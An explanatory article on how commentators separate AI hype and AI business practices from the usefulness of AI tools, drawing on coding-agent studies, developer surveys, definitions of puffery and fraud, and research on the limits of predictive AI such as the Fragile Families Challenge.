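# AI hype, AI scams and the usefulness of AI tools: where commentators draw the line and why they disagree

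## What is being argued about: AI tools, the companies that sell them, and hype

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. It reached a wide public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and people have argued ever since about how much of what its makers promise is true. They argue about the tools, such as whether a chatbot's answers are sound or whether a program that writes code saves programmers any time. They also argue about the business around the tools, in which companies raise enormous sums based on forecasts and some sellers lie about their products. Many commentators hold that the tools and the business should be judged separately, so a person can think the business overblown, and even dishonest in places, and still find the tools useful (the separation argument). Critics reply that nobody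 can judge the tools apart from the companies that build, price and control them. Others doubt the harsh judgement of the business too, since much of what sceptics once dismissed as hype has come true.

Groups that agree about most other things are divided over AI. *The AI Conundrum* (2025), a blog post on the split among scientifically literate sceptics, attributes it partly to confirmation bias and partly to where people look. People who look at AI-generated video see flashy toys that exploit other people's creative work, while people who read science news see researchers finish months of analysis in hours. The post concludes that AI "is hype, but also a powerful tool", which few people on any side would deny. It is harder to tell which claims are hype and which are sound, and doing so requires some vocabulary.

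### Language models

Most of the tools in dispute run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce language and code. Engineers first cut the text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make the real next token a little more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Its developers then train it to follow requests as an assistant, using examples of good answers and tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that have to pass a test.

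LLMs can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, which is usually called hallucination. Their method helps explain this, because a probable continuation of a text is often true but not guaranteed to be.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, traces the development of LLMs from the transformer, the 2017 network design on which they rest, through OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to ChatGPT. In July 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on 159 gigabytes of Python code. It solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt. By mid-2026 at least ten companies sold leading models for coding, and according to the review, no single model had stayed the usual choice for longer than about six months since June 2024. That pace matters to the dispute because a careful study of "AI" covers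 particular models at a particular date, and by the time it appears many users have moved on to others.

### Three generations of coding tools

Programming provides the best evidence on whether AI tools work as promised, because programmers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. Most keep their work in a version-control system, which stores a project's history, and many share it through GitHub, a platform that Microsoft owns. A commit is a saved set of related edits to code, with a short description, that the programmer can later undo. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. Colleagues review it, sometimes ask for alterations, and accept or reject it. A release is a numbered version made available to users with a list of changes.

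*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, sorts AI coding tools into three generations. Each generation does more of the work between writing a line of code and releasing it than the last before a person has to step in. A programmer who maintains a hotel's booking website might use all three.

Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Editors have offered a crude version since the 1990s, but it could only suggest names that already existed in the code. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, was the first widely adopted tool built on an LLM. When the hotel's programmer types the note "check that departure falls after arrival", the tool proposes the four or five lines that do the check. The programmer can accept them with one keystroke but still decides what goes where, and the tool changes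 nothing else.

Interactive coding agents arrived in early 2025. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and corrects its own work over many steps, and an interactive one does this while a person watches. For example, a programmer might ask the agent to add a late check-in option to a booking form. The agent finds the relevant files, changes the form, the database and the confirmation email, and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it revises the code and runs the tests again. The programmer approves or rejects the edits and makes the commit.

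Autonomous agents take on a whole task and report back when they finish. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that programmers can assign a problem from the project's list, as they would a human colleague. The hotel's programmer assigns it a complaint that guests abroad see the wrong arrival time, and goes home. The agent, running on a remote computer, finds the fault, writes and tests a correction, and opens a draft pull request, which the programmer reads in the morning. In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, even these agents stop at the pull request, and people still decide what to merge and when to release.

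The last two generations differ more in how closely people supervise the tools than in the technology itself. The coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from its rival Anthropic, can be used with close supervision or with little. Some people supervise them very little. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred Codex agents at once to review every change to a project, and ended up with an OpenAI bill of $1,305,088.81 in thirty days. The developers defended the bill as a deliberate expense of automating so much.

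The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for a way of programming with AI in which a person describes what the program should do, runs the result to see whether it works, and never reads the code. Michels and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison, who says that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood everything the LLM wrote is not vibe coding. A careful professional and a person who could not say what the program contains can therefore use the same agent, and a finding about one kind of user may not apply to the other.

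*Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in GitHub projects and found that their use grew rapidly from March 2025, including in established organisations. It also found that commits with an agent as author or co-author were larger than those that people wrote alone. Commit size only measures volume, though, and a long change may be worth less than a short one.

Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced application of generative AI to date, and they warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. A good result for coding tools is therefore weak evidence about AI in fields such as law or teaching.

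### Hype, puffery, fraud and bubbles

Hype is promotion that claims more for a technology, now or in the future, than the evidence supports. Puffery is vague praise that the law does not treat as a statement of fact. Fraud is a knowing or reckless false statement of fact, made to obtain money or another advantage. People use these words loosely in argument, often as if they differed only in how bad they are, so it helps to distinguish them. Suppose the founder of a company that sells a coding agent makes four remarks to an investor over lunch.

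The statement "Ours is the most exciting coding tool in the world" is puffery, an opinion too vague to test. Investors who lose money by relying on it are solely at fault.

A founder might tell an investor, "In three years no bank will employ a programmer." This forecast is hype if the founder has no good grounds for it, but nobody can show today that it is false, and it might come true. A founder who privately expected the opposite would be in a worse position, having misled the investor about what the founder believes, which is a present fact.

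A founder might tell an investor, "Our agent makes programmers 40% faster," when the company has never measured this. This is a factual claim with a number in it, so the investor can fairly ask where the number came from. The claim is certainly hype, because there is no evidence for it. Whether it is also fraud depends on whether it is false and on the founder's state of mind. Misreading a small pilot study would be a mistake, but inventing the figure to win the investment, without caring whether it was true, would be reckless.

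If a founder says that two hundred banks already pay for an AI tool, but saw in the accounts that morning that only three do, the founder is lying to get money, which is fraud.

How extravagant a remark sounds is a poor guide to its legal risk. The forecast is the wildest of the four remarks but among the least likely to end in court, while the lie about the banks sounds almost dull. Legal tests are more detailed than these definitions and differ between countries. The lie is also no evidence of how well the agent writes code, and the agent might be excellent. But if the founder passes off the work of hired programmers as the agent's output, the deception concerns the tool itself. This is a case of AI washing, which means falsely claiming or overstating the use of AI in a product or company.

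A bubble is a period in which investment and prices rise far above what the underlying business can repay. It can form without anyone lying, if enough people believe the same optimistic forecast, and it can form around a technology that works. *The AI Conundrum* cites the early web, when an internet bubble that was mostly hype grew and burst, but the web still went on to change how people shop, get their news and spend their time. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that the tools are useless, and the shares could be overpriced even if the tools are useful.

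### Cryptocurrencies, tokens and NFTs

Critics of AI often compare it with cryptocurrency, whose booms attracted many of the same investors and many swindlers. A cryptocurrency is a digital asset meant to work as money. Many computers jointly maintain the ledger that records who owns it, with no bank in charge. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, is the best known. A crypto token is a unit that someone issues on such a ledger. It may represent a share in a venture, a right to use a service, or nothing more than the hope that its price will rise. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of language models, which are fragments of text. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique token that usually points to a digital item such as a picture. Owning the token does not generally give the buyer copyright in the picture or prevent others from copying it.

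### How studies measure a tool's effect

The most direct way to check the founder's figure of 40% is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the condition. Researchers might toss a coin for each of several hundred tasks to decide whether the programmer may use the agent.

Chance pushes the estimate from any such trial up or down, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate. They usually use a 95% interval, calculated so that if they repeated the study many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. If a trial finds that programmers are 10% faster with a tool, but the interval runs from 5% slower to 25% faster, the trial has not settled whether the tool helps.

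A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Programmers may start using an agent just as a busy project begins, and comparing their output before and after would then attribute the project's extra work to the agent. In an observational study, Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier whose activity over the previous twelve weeks had been similar. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe. Random assignment also balances hidden differences, on average, but it doesn't control who agrees to join a trial or which tasks they bring to it. Published results for coding tools range from a clear slowdown to large gains, and much of the argument over them is about selection effects.

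### Use and money in late 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. This is the company's own count, and it includes both people who asked one idle question and people who work in ChatGPT all day. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has no use for the product.

The spending is on a similar scale. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, and gets as much as $828 billion. These company-wide budgets include some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the growth is mostly in data centres and chips. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a figure above $720 billion for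 the four companies other than SpaceX, nearly three times their level of two years ago. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) estimates that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud division, which rents out computing power, more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Microsoft's finance chief still saw more demand than the company could supply. Yet in the same quarter, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, all of the five big spenders except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share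 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about this spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a poor forecast. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the investments fail, the companies' borrowing could make credit more expensive for other businesses, and a slump among the technology giants could spread through the wider economy.

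## The argument for judging the AI business and AI tools separately

The separation argument starts from cases where a tool has plainly done something for its user, such as the overnight correction to the hotel's booking website, and the fortunes of its maker make no difference. Its advocates usually put it in a sentence or two, but it has four premises:

1. AI tools do some tasks well.
2. The companies that sell the tools claim far more for them.
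3. The falsity of a seller's claim is no evidence that the tool fails at other tasks.
4. Critics who deny that the tools are useful lose readers who have found them useful.

If the premises about tools, sellers and evidence are right, a verdict on either the AI business or AI tools does not settle the verdict on the other. A programmer who saves an hour a day with an agent has learned something about the agent, but very little about its maker's prediction that banks will stop employing programmers in three years.

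The premise about readers gives critics a practical reason, based on persuasion, to admit that the tools are useful. It would hold even if the satisfied readers were mistaken.

### Three critics who find the tools useful

The fullest statement of this argument is *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, an April 2024 essay by the software engineer Molly White. White was already known as a critic of cryptocurrency, and her first tests of AI tools went badly enough that she privately wrote the technology off. She later spent more time with the tools to form an informed opinion. For writing, the results were modest. When she asked Anthropic's model Claude to proofread a newsletter, it listed eight problems. Four were real mistakes, and a fifth was a real mistake inside a quotation. She notes that ordinary proofreading software also works quite well and doesn't invent errors.

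She found using the tools for coding "far more compelling". Copilot and ChatGPT saved her from looking up fiddly details of web styling and database queries, and they wrote routine code for tests. ChatGPT also wrote a short program to convert her list of favourite blogs from one file format to another, which worked once she filled in the file's location. When she was building a Chrome extension, Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that did not work, so she turned it off. She compares using the tools to delegating to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

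Her example of a seller's exaggeration is a Microsoft Super Bowl commercial in which someone asks Copilot to write the code for a 3D open-world game. When White made the same request, GitHub Copilot returned an apology and a few lines of code for moving one object around. The commercial was unrealistic, but Copilot was still good at routine test code. White nevertheless concludes that the benefits "seem to pale in comparison to the costs".

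The technologist and blogger Anil Dash (2025) says in *The Majority AI View* that most people in his profession draw the same distinction. According to Dash, the engineers, product managers and others who build technology agree that LLMs "have utility". They also agree that the industry overhypes LLMs, forces them on everyone and ignores valid criticism, which makes it hard to concentrate on the legitimate uses. He wants people to treat AI as a "normal technology", a phrase he takes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He says outsiders rarely hear this view because technology companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff, and those who remain fear that seeming unenthusiastic would hurt their careers. Unlike White, Dash doesn't name any particular task that the tools do well.

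Q McCallum, who writes Complex Machinery, a newsletter about risk and AI, makes the distinction most explicitly. *It's just a tool* (August 2026) separates "genAI-the-hype-wave" from "genAI-the-tool". The hype wave is the promoters whose predictions repeatedly fail to come true on time. The tool does some things well and others poorly, and McCallum encourages people and businesses to use it for what it does well.

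McCallum counts only three uses that might be large enough to justify the investment in generative AI, and considers only one of them, software development, legitimate. The other two are "sleaze", which ranges from fraud to propaganda, and drumming up interest in generative AI itself. Even in software, McCallum sees real gains only for experienced professionals who know how to delegate. Executives order all their staff to use the tools without telling them what for, and some employees waste tokens to keep the boss happy. McCallum suspects that the consequences of these orders, and of amateurs' vibe-coded apps, could make the return on AI coding negative.

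### Useful to whom, and at what cost

These critics all judge AI tools separately from the AI business, but they reach different verdicts. White thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Dash mostly objects to how companies promote and impose the tools, and believes that AI could be run better. McCallum recommends the tools for suitable jobs but doubts that they will ever earn back the money spent on them. They can disagree like this because a tool can be useful without being worth its drawbacks or the money spent on it.

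A tool is useful if it improves on what its user would otherwise have done. White had more success with ChatGPT than with Google when a word was on the tip of her tongue, but she could usually find the word with Google if she tried hard enough, so the gain was small. Whether a tool is worth using depends on whether the gain outweighs the drawbacks, and on whose drawbacks are counted. The hotel's programmer has to consider the time spent checking the agent's work, and the hotel's owner also has to consider the bill. Investors need the payments of all customers together to cover the cost of the data centres. White includes the harm to people who never chose to take part, such as the badly paid workers who label training data, the writers whose work companies used without consent, and the victims of faked sexual images. A programmer could therefore be right that an agent is worth its subscription,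 while an investor is right to avoid the company that makes it and White is right that society loses overall.

The two judgements can also differ within one person's work. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes an engineer who found coding tools useful but thought they encouraged laziness. The engineer went back to writing most code by hand, which he considers the only way to understand it properly, and kept LLMs for narrow jobs such as tests and throwaway scripts.

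White doesn't quantify either side of the trade-off she weighs, and both sides have changed since April 2024. She tested autocomplete and chatbots about a year before interactive coding agents arrived. The intern comparison now understates what the tools can do, and McCallum, who is at least as critical of the industry, calls agents a "force multiplier" for skilled developers. Spending on data centres has also grown enormously. Her conclusion may still be correct, but it needs to be checked against current tools and spending.

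McCallum's doubts about the return on investment have a different weakness. McCallum grants that there are at least tens of small uses, such as touching up an email, but dismisses them as too minor to matter. These uses might add up to a large one across all of OpenAI's users, but McCallum does not estimate the total.

### Do most technical workers agree?

Dash bases his claim of a majority on the technology experts he talks to, "virtually 100%" of whom he says feel as he does. Those experts are hardly a random sample, and another insider's conversations went differently. MalwareTech, a security researcher and blogger, regularly uses LLMs and considers them neither useless nor revolutionary. According to MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, most reasonable people hold one of three opinions. Some think the technology is unsustainable and the hype will be short-lived.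 Others expect a breakthrough that will justify the hype. The rest think the tools are exceedingly valuable for a narrow purpose and mostly hype beyond it. Only this third opinion is much like the view Dash describes.

Surveys are a better test, at least of whether developers like the tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The table compares attitudes to using AI tools at work in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), where 33,412 people answered the question, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), where 14,428 did.

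| Attitude | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Favourable (2026: "somewhat favourable") | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent or neutral | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Unfavourable (2026: "somewhat unfavourable") | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Unsure | 2.3% | 1.2% |

A clear majority was favourable in both years, which supports Dash's claim that LLMs are useful. But about a fifth of respondents were unfavourable each time, which is hard to reconcile with the "extraordinary degree of consistency" he describes. Some of them may agree with him that LLMs have their uses but give more weight to the drawbacks.

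These respondents are not a random sample either. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. Surveys about AI probably lean further towards AI users, as the organisers of one survey of 7,258 people admit in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*.

Other polls also find that most people in the industry think the tools help them. Google's DORA team, which studies how organisations develop software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that 90% of them used AI at work and more than 80% said it had raised their productivity. Google sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

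The size of the benefit that people report is much less stable. In the *Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) from Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, 26% reported saving ten hours or more, and 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so they are unlikely to have lost most of their value. Perhaps different people answered, or developers had begun to subtract the time they spend correcting AI output. The reported savings may be a fair measure of developers' mood, but they are a poor measure of what the tools can do, because they fell so far in a year.

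Developers can like a tool without trusting it. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, reported by 66%, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite". On complex tasks, 40% rated the tools bad or very poor and 30% rated them good, which fits the modest premise that the tools do *some* tasks well.

In 2026 Stack Overflow announced a "huge increase" in trust, with more than 87% of respondents saying they trusted AI output to some degree. Most of that jump could come from a change in the question. In 2025 respondents chose a point on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose among statements, and 48% picked the most popular one, "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that statement without changing their mind. Only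 7% said they trusted AI with important decisions at work.

None of these published results shows how many developers think AI is overhyped, so that part of Dash's claim remains untested. A very favourable respondent might believe everything the sellers promise or love the tools but despise the marketing.

Some evidence supports Dash's claim that companies force AI tools on people. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* covers a survey of 700 practitioners and managers in five countries, commissioned by the software company Harness, in which 54% of developers said they fear performance evaluations linked to their use of AI. This suggests pressure, but it doesn't show how many employers require people to use AI. The developers in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* include a designer whose company tells staff to use agents for broad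 changes to its code. All of them spoke anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retribution from their employers. That fits Dash's explanation of why the public hears so little from people like them, although a handful of interviews can't show how common the fear is.

### Readers who already use the tools

White writes that when critics dismiss AI outright, people who have benefited from it think "wait, that's not been my experience at all". She offers no evidence for this, but the number of people who could react that way has grown. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of its respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

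People who use the tools more often also trust them more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Using the tools may build trust, or people who trust them may use them more. Either way, a critic who calls the tools worthless contradicts the daily experience of many readers.

Some sceptical writers have already moderated their views. Hackaday's *AI For The Skeptics* (2026) tells readers who are sick of low-quality AI content that LLMs "have their uses", annoying as that may be. mathbabe's *What's the right way to talk about AI* (2025) recommends taking AI seriously without pretending it is the answer to anyone's dreams, and examining it separately in each context where people use it.

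It is still a guess that critics lose more readers than they gain by dismissing AI tools outright, since doing so may appeal to the fifth of developers who dislike the tools. Readers' experience can also mislead them. MalwareTech suspects that many people feel more productive with LLMs than they are, and if so, a critic could lose readers and still be right. The premise is good advice for addressing people who use AI, but it doesn't prove that the tools help them.

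### When the seller has a record of false claims

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a seller's false claim about one of a tool's abilities is no evidence about the others. Buyers do not normally think this way. Someone who catches a car dealer lying about a car's mileage will, with good reason, doubt what the dealer says about its brakes.

Suppose the hotel's programmer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new agent can move the booking database to another system safely. The seller says it can. If this seller would say so nine times out of ten when it was true, and only one time in ten when it was false, the programmer's confidence should rise to 90%. But if the seller has a record of saying whatever closes a sale, and would say the same in either case, the programmer's confidence should stay at 50% because the statement carries no information.

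A programmer therefore learns nothing from the claims of a seller with a bad record. In this simple case, the bad record doesn't lower the programmer's confidence below where it started, and it doesn't weaken the evidence of what the programmer has already seen the agent do. White's experience with Copilot fits this pattern. The commercial gave her no reason to expect good code, but her own trials did for small and routine jobs.

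The premise is too strong as it stands, because a false claim can be some evidence of how the product will do on other tasks, particularly similar ones. If the seller said that the agent could build a whole booking system unaided, and it lost track of the job halfway through, the same weakness might well spoil a long database migration. Even a lie about customer numbers is a faint sign against the product, because the seller of an excellent product has less need to lie. But this evidence is usually weak, and a few direct trials of the task in question will outweigh it.

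The argument still supports a narrower rule, that a seller's dishonesty is a poor reason to reject results users can check themselves. Many developers already seem to follow a similar rule. Besides the 48% who trust output they can easily verify, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on, where a mistake can do harm before anyone notices it.

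The rule gives much less protection when checking is hard. The designer who spoke to 404 Media said staff had no way to check whether so much agent-written code was secure, especially with hundreds of colleagues producing more of it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 81% of respondents worried about the security and privacy of data when using agents, and privacy is even harder to check than the security of code. A programmer can run the code an agent writes but cannot inspect what the company does with the files the agent has read. The customer must rely mostly on the company's word, so its record of false claims matters a great deal.

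## Two other places to draw the line: the kind of task, and who controls the tool

The separation argument distinguishes AI tools from the companies that sell them. Some critics think it is more useful to distinguish between the products themselves, since a program that writes database queries and a program that scores a job applicant's character have little in common except the name AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, from whom Dash took the phrase "normal technology", sort products by the task they are supposed to do. The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow sorts them by whether people control the products they work with.

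### Snake oil

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Swindlers thrive because buyers don't know what a vehicle should be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "AI" causes the same confusion.

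Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes their definition of AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". White's failed request for a 3D game showed that Copilot did not work as advertised in 2024, but a better model might. The word "cannot" limits the term to AI that would fail even with a better model.

Narayanan and Kapoor find most of it in predictive AI, which estimates what will happen to a particular person so that an institution can act on the estimate. Courts use it to guess whether a defendant will commit another crime, and employers use it to guess whether an applicant will do well. They are cautiously optimistic about generative AI, which they call immature and unreliable, though they consider its progress "genuine and remarkable". Predictive AI, they write, "often does not work at all". In one case they describe, software predicted that an 85-year-old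 American patient would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. After seventeen days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying.

They say in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that the book also covers AI that does harm even if it works well, such as face recognition for mass surveillance.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines eight influential predictive systems and identifies seven recurring flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix. One is that the predictions are poor. Epic, a healthcare technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63. Other flaws would remain even if the predictions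 were good. For example, a court that sets a high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best evidence that lives are hard to predict comes from a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Narayanan is one of the paper's many co-authors.

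The contest used a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visited their homes, at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These were the child's school grades, the child's "grit", or perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the child's main carer had been laid off, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The organisers gave contestants the true outcomes for half the families to build their models with, and kept back the rest to test the predictions.

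In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries. The organisers scored them with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small improvement over guessing the average. If those guesses typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 of a grade point, the model would typically miss by about 0.63.

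More elaborate methods barely helped. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the entries. An expert chose the variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. The teams used a wide range of techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. If the teams had been held back by a lack of computing power or clever modelling, some should have predicted much better than others.

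Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for everyone who looks identical in the data. More cases or a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among those identical-looking people, and no method can reduce it without new information.

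The interviews showed where some of that variation came from. The winning model predicted that a boy the researchers call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The data ended when the children were nine, so nobody could have found these events in it, even with a more powerful computer.

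Asking more questions only partly helps. Each new variable can reduce irreducible error, but it also multiplies the possible combinations a model has to learn about. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, the possible sets of answers would have far outnumbered the people who have ever lived.

### How much the contest proves

The contest covered six outcomes, one group of families and a gap of six years, and its organisers say predictability probably differs for other outcomes, groups and time spans. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable on such evidence, because it may be unpredictable only from the information people have now, and nobody can know what they will be able to measure later. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also rejects the conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable, but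 accepts that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected models did no better than guessing the average. The poor results in the contest were therefore not simply due to an unlucky choice of six outcomes. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

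The small number of families is not enough to explain the poor predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used official records on the whole Dutch population. Researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Their predictions were scored using F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1. The best model trained on the records of about four million people scored 0.59, and a language model given extra training on life histories written out as text scored 0.57. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people improved predictions very little.

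A model based on a survey of only 1,382 people scored higher, at 0.76. Births were more common in that sample, which inflates the score, but the survey model also did better when the researchers compared both models on the same people. The survey had the advantage of asking people whether they planned to have children. A model that used only their answers to that question scored 0.64.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated how much chance in conception and pregnancy limits prediction, and put the ceiling for the survey at between 0.86 and 0.94. Real models fell well short of it. The gap could come from poor data, poor methods or kinds of chance that the simulation left out. Narayanan and Kapoor call many of predictive AI's flaws inherent, but these results don't support so strong a claim about accuracy. The results do show that neither a language model nor millions of extra cases was enough,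 so a buyer should want strong evidence before believing a seller who promises otherwise.

Inaccurate predictions can still be useful. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht agrees that predictive AI makes serious mistakes, but argues that it should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide who gets parole or a hospital bed, and that they make more. He says that decades of research favour simple scoring rules over intuition, and that a biased algorithm is easier to repair than a biased judge. A model that is often wrong about individuals could still help a court a lot over thousands of cases. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% with no increase in crime.

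That is a good reply to anyone who would reject a tool merely for being inaccurate, but it doesn't answer Wang and colleagues' objections about what happens after the prediction. The bail figure is also only an estimate of what a model could achieve, and a product on sale may not do as well. Salganik and colleagues suggest that policymakers check whether a complex model beats both a simple one and the experts, and whether the improvement is worth the cost.

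### What "normal technology" added

*AI Snake Oil* was mostly about products already on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor turned to the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people should not think of AI as something like a separate species, as both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts tend to do. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

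Their argument depends on how technologies spread. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates the steps with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because organisations change slowly. A forecast can therefore be hype even when the tool works, if it assumes that a new ability will transform an industry as soon as it exists. According to the review, they regard diffusion as still a distant goal. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's popularity unless diffusion means that organisations change how they work, not just that many people use a chatbot.

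In 2026 they have been writing about much more capable systems than the book covered. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

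In November the pair and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect it to keep improving quickly. They criticise AI executives who ignore the obstacles to social change and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

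They also draw a new line between tasks within generative AI. They see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The result covers only the agents tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

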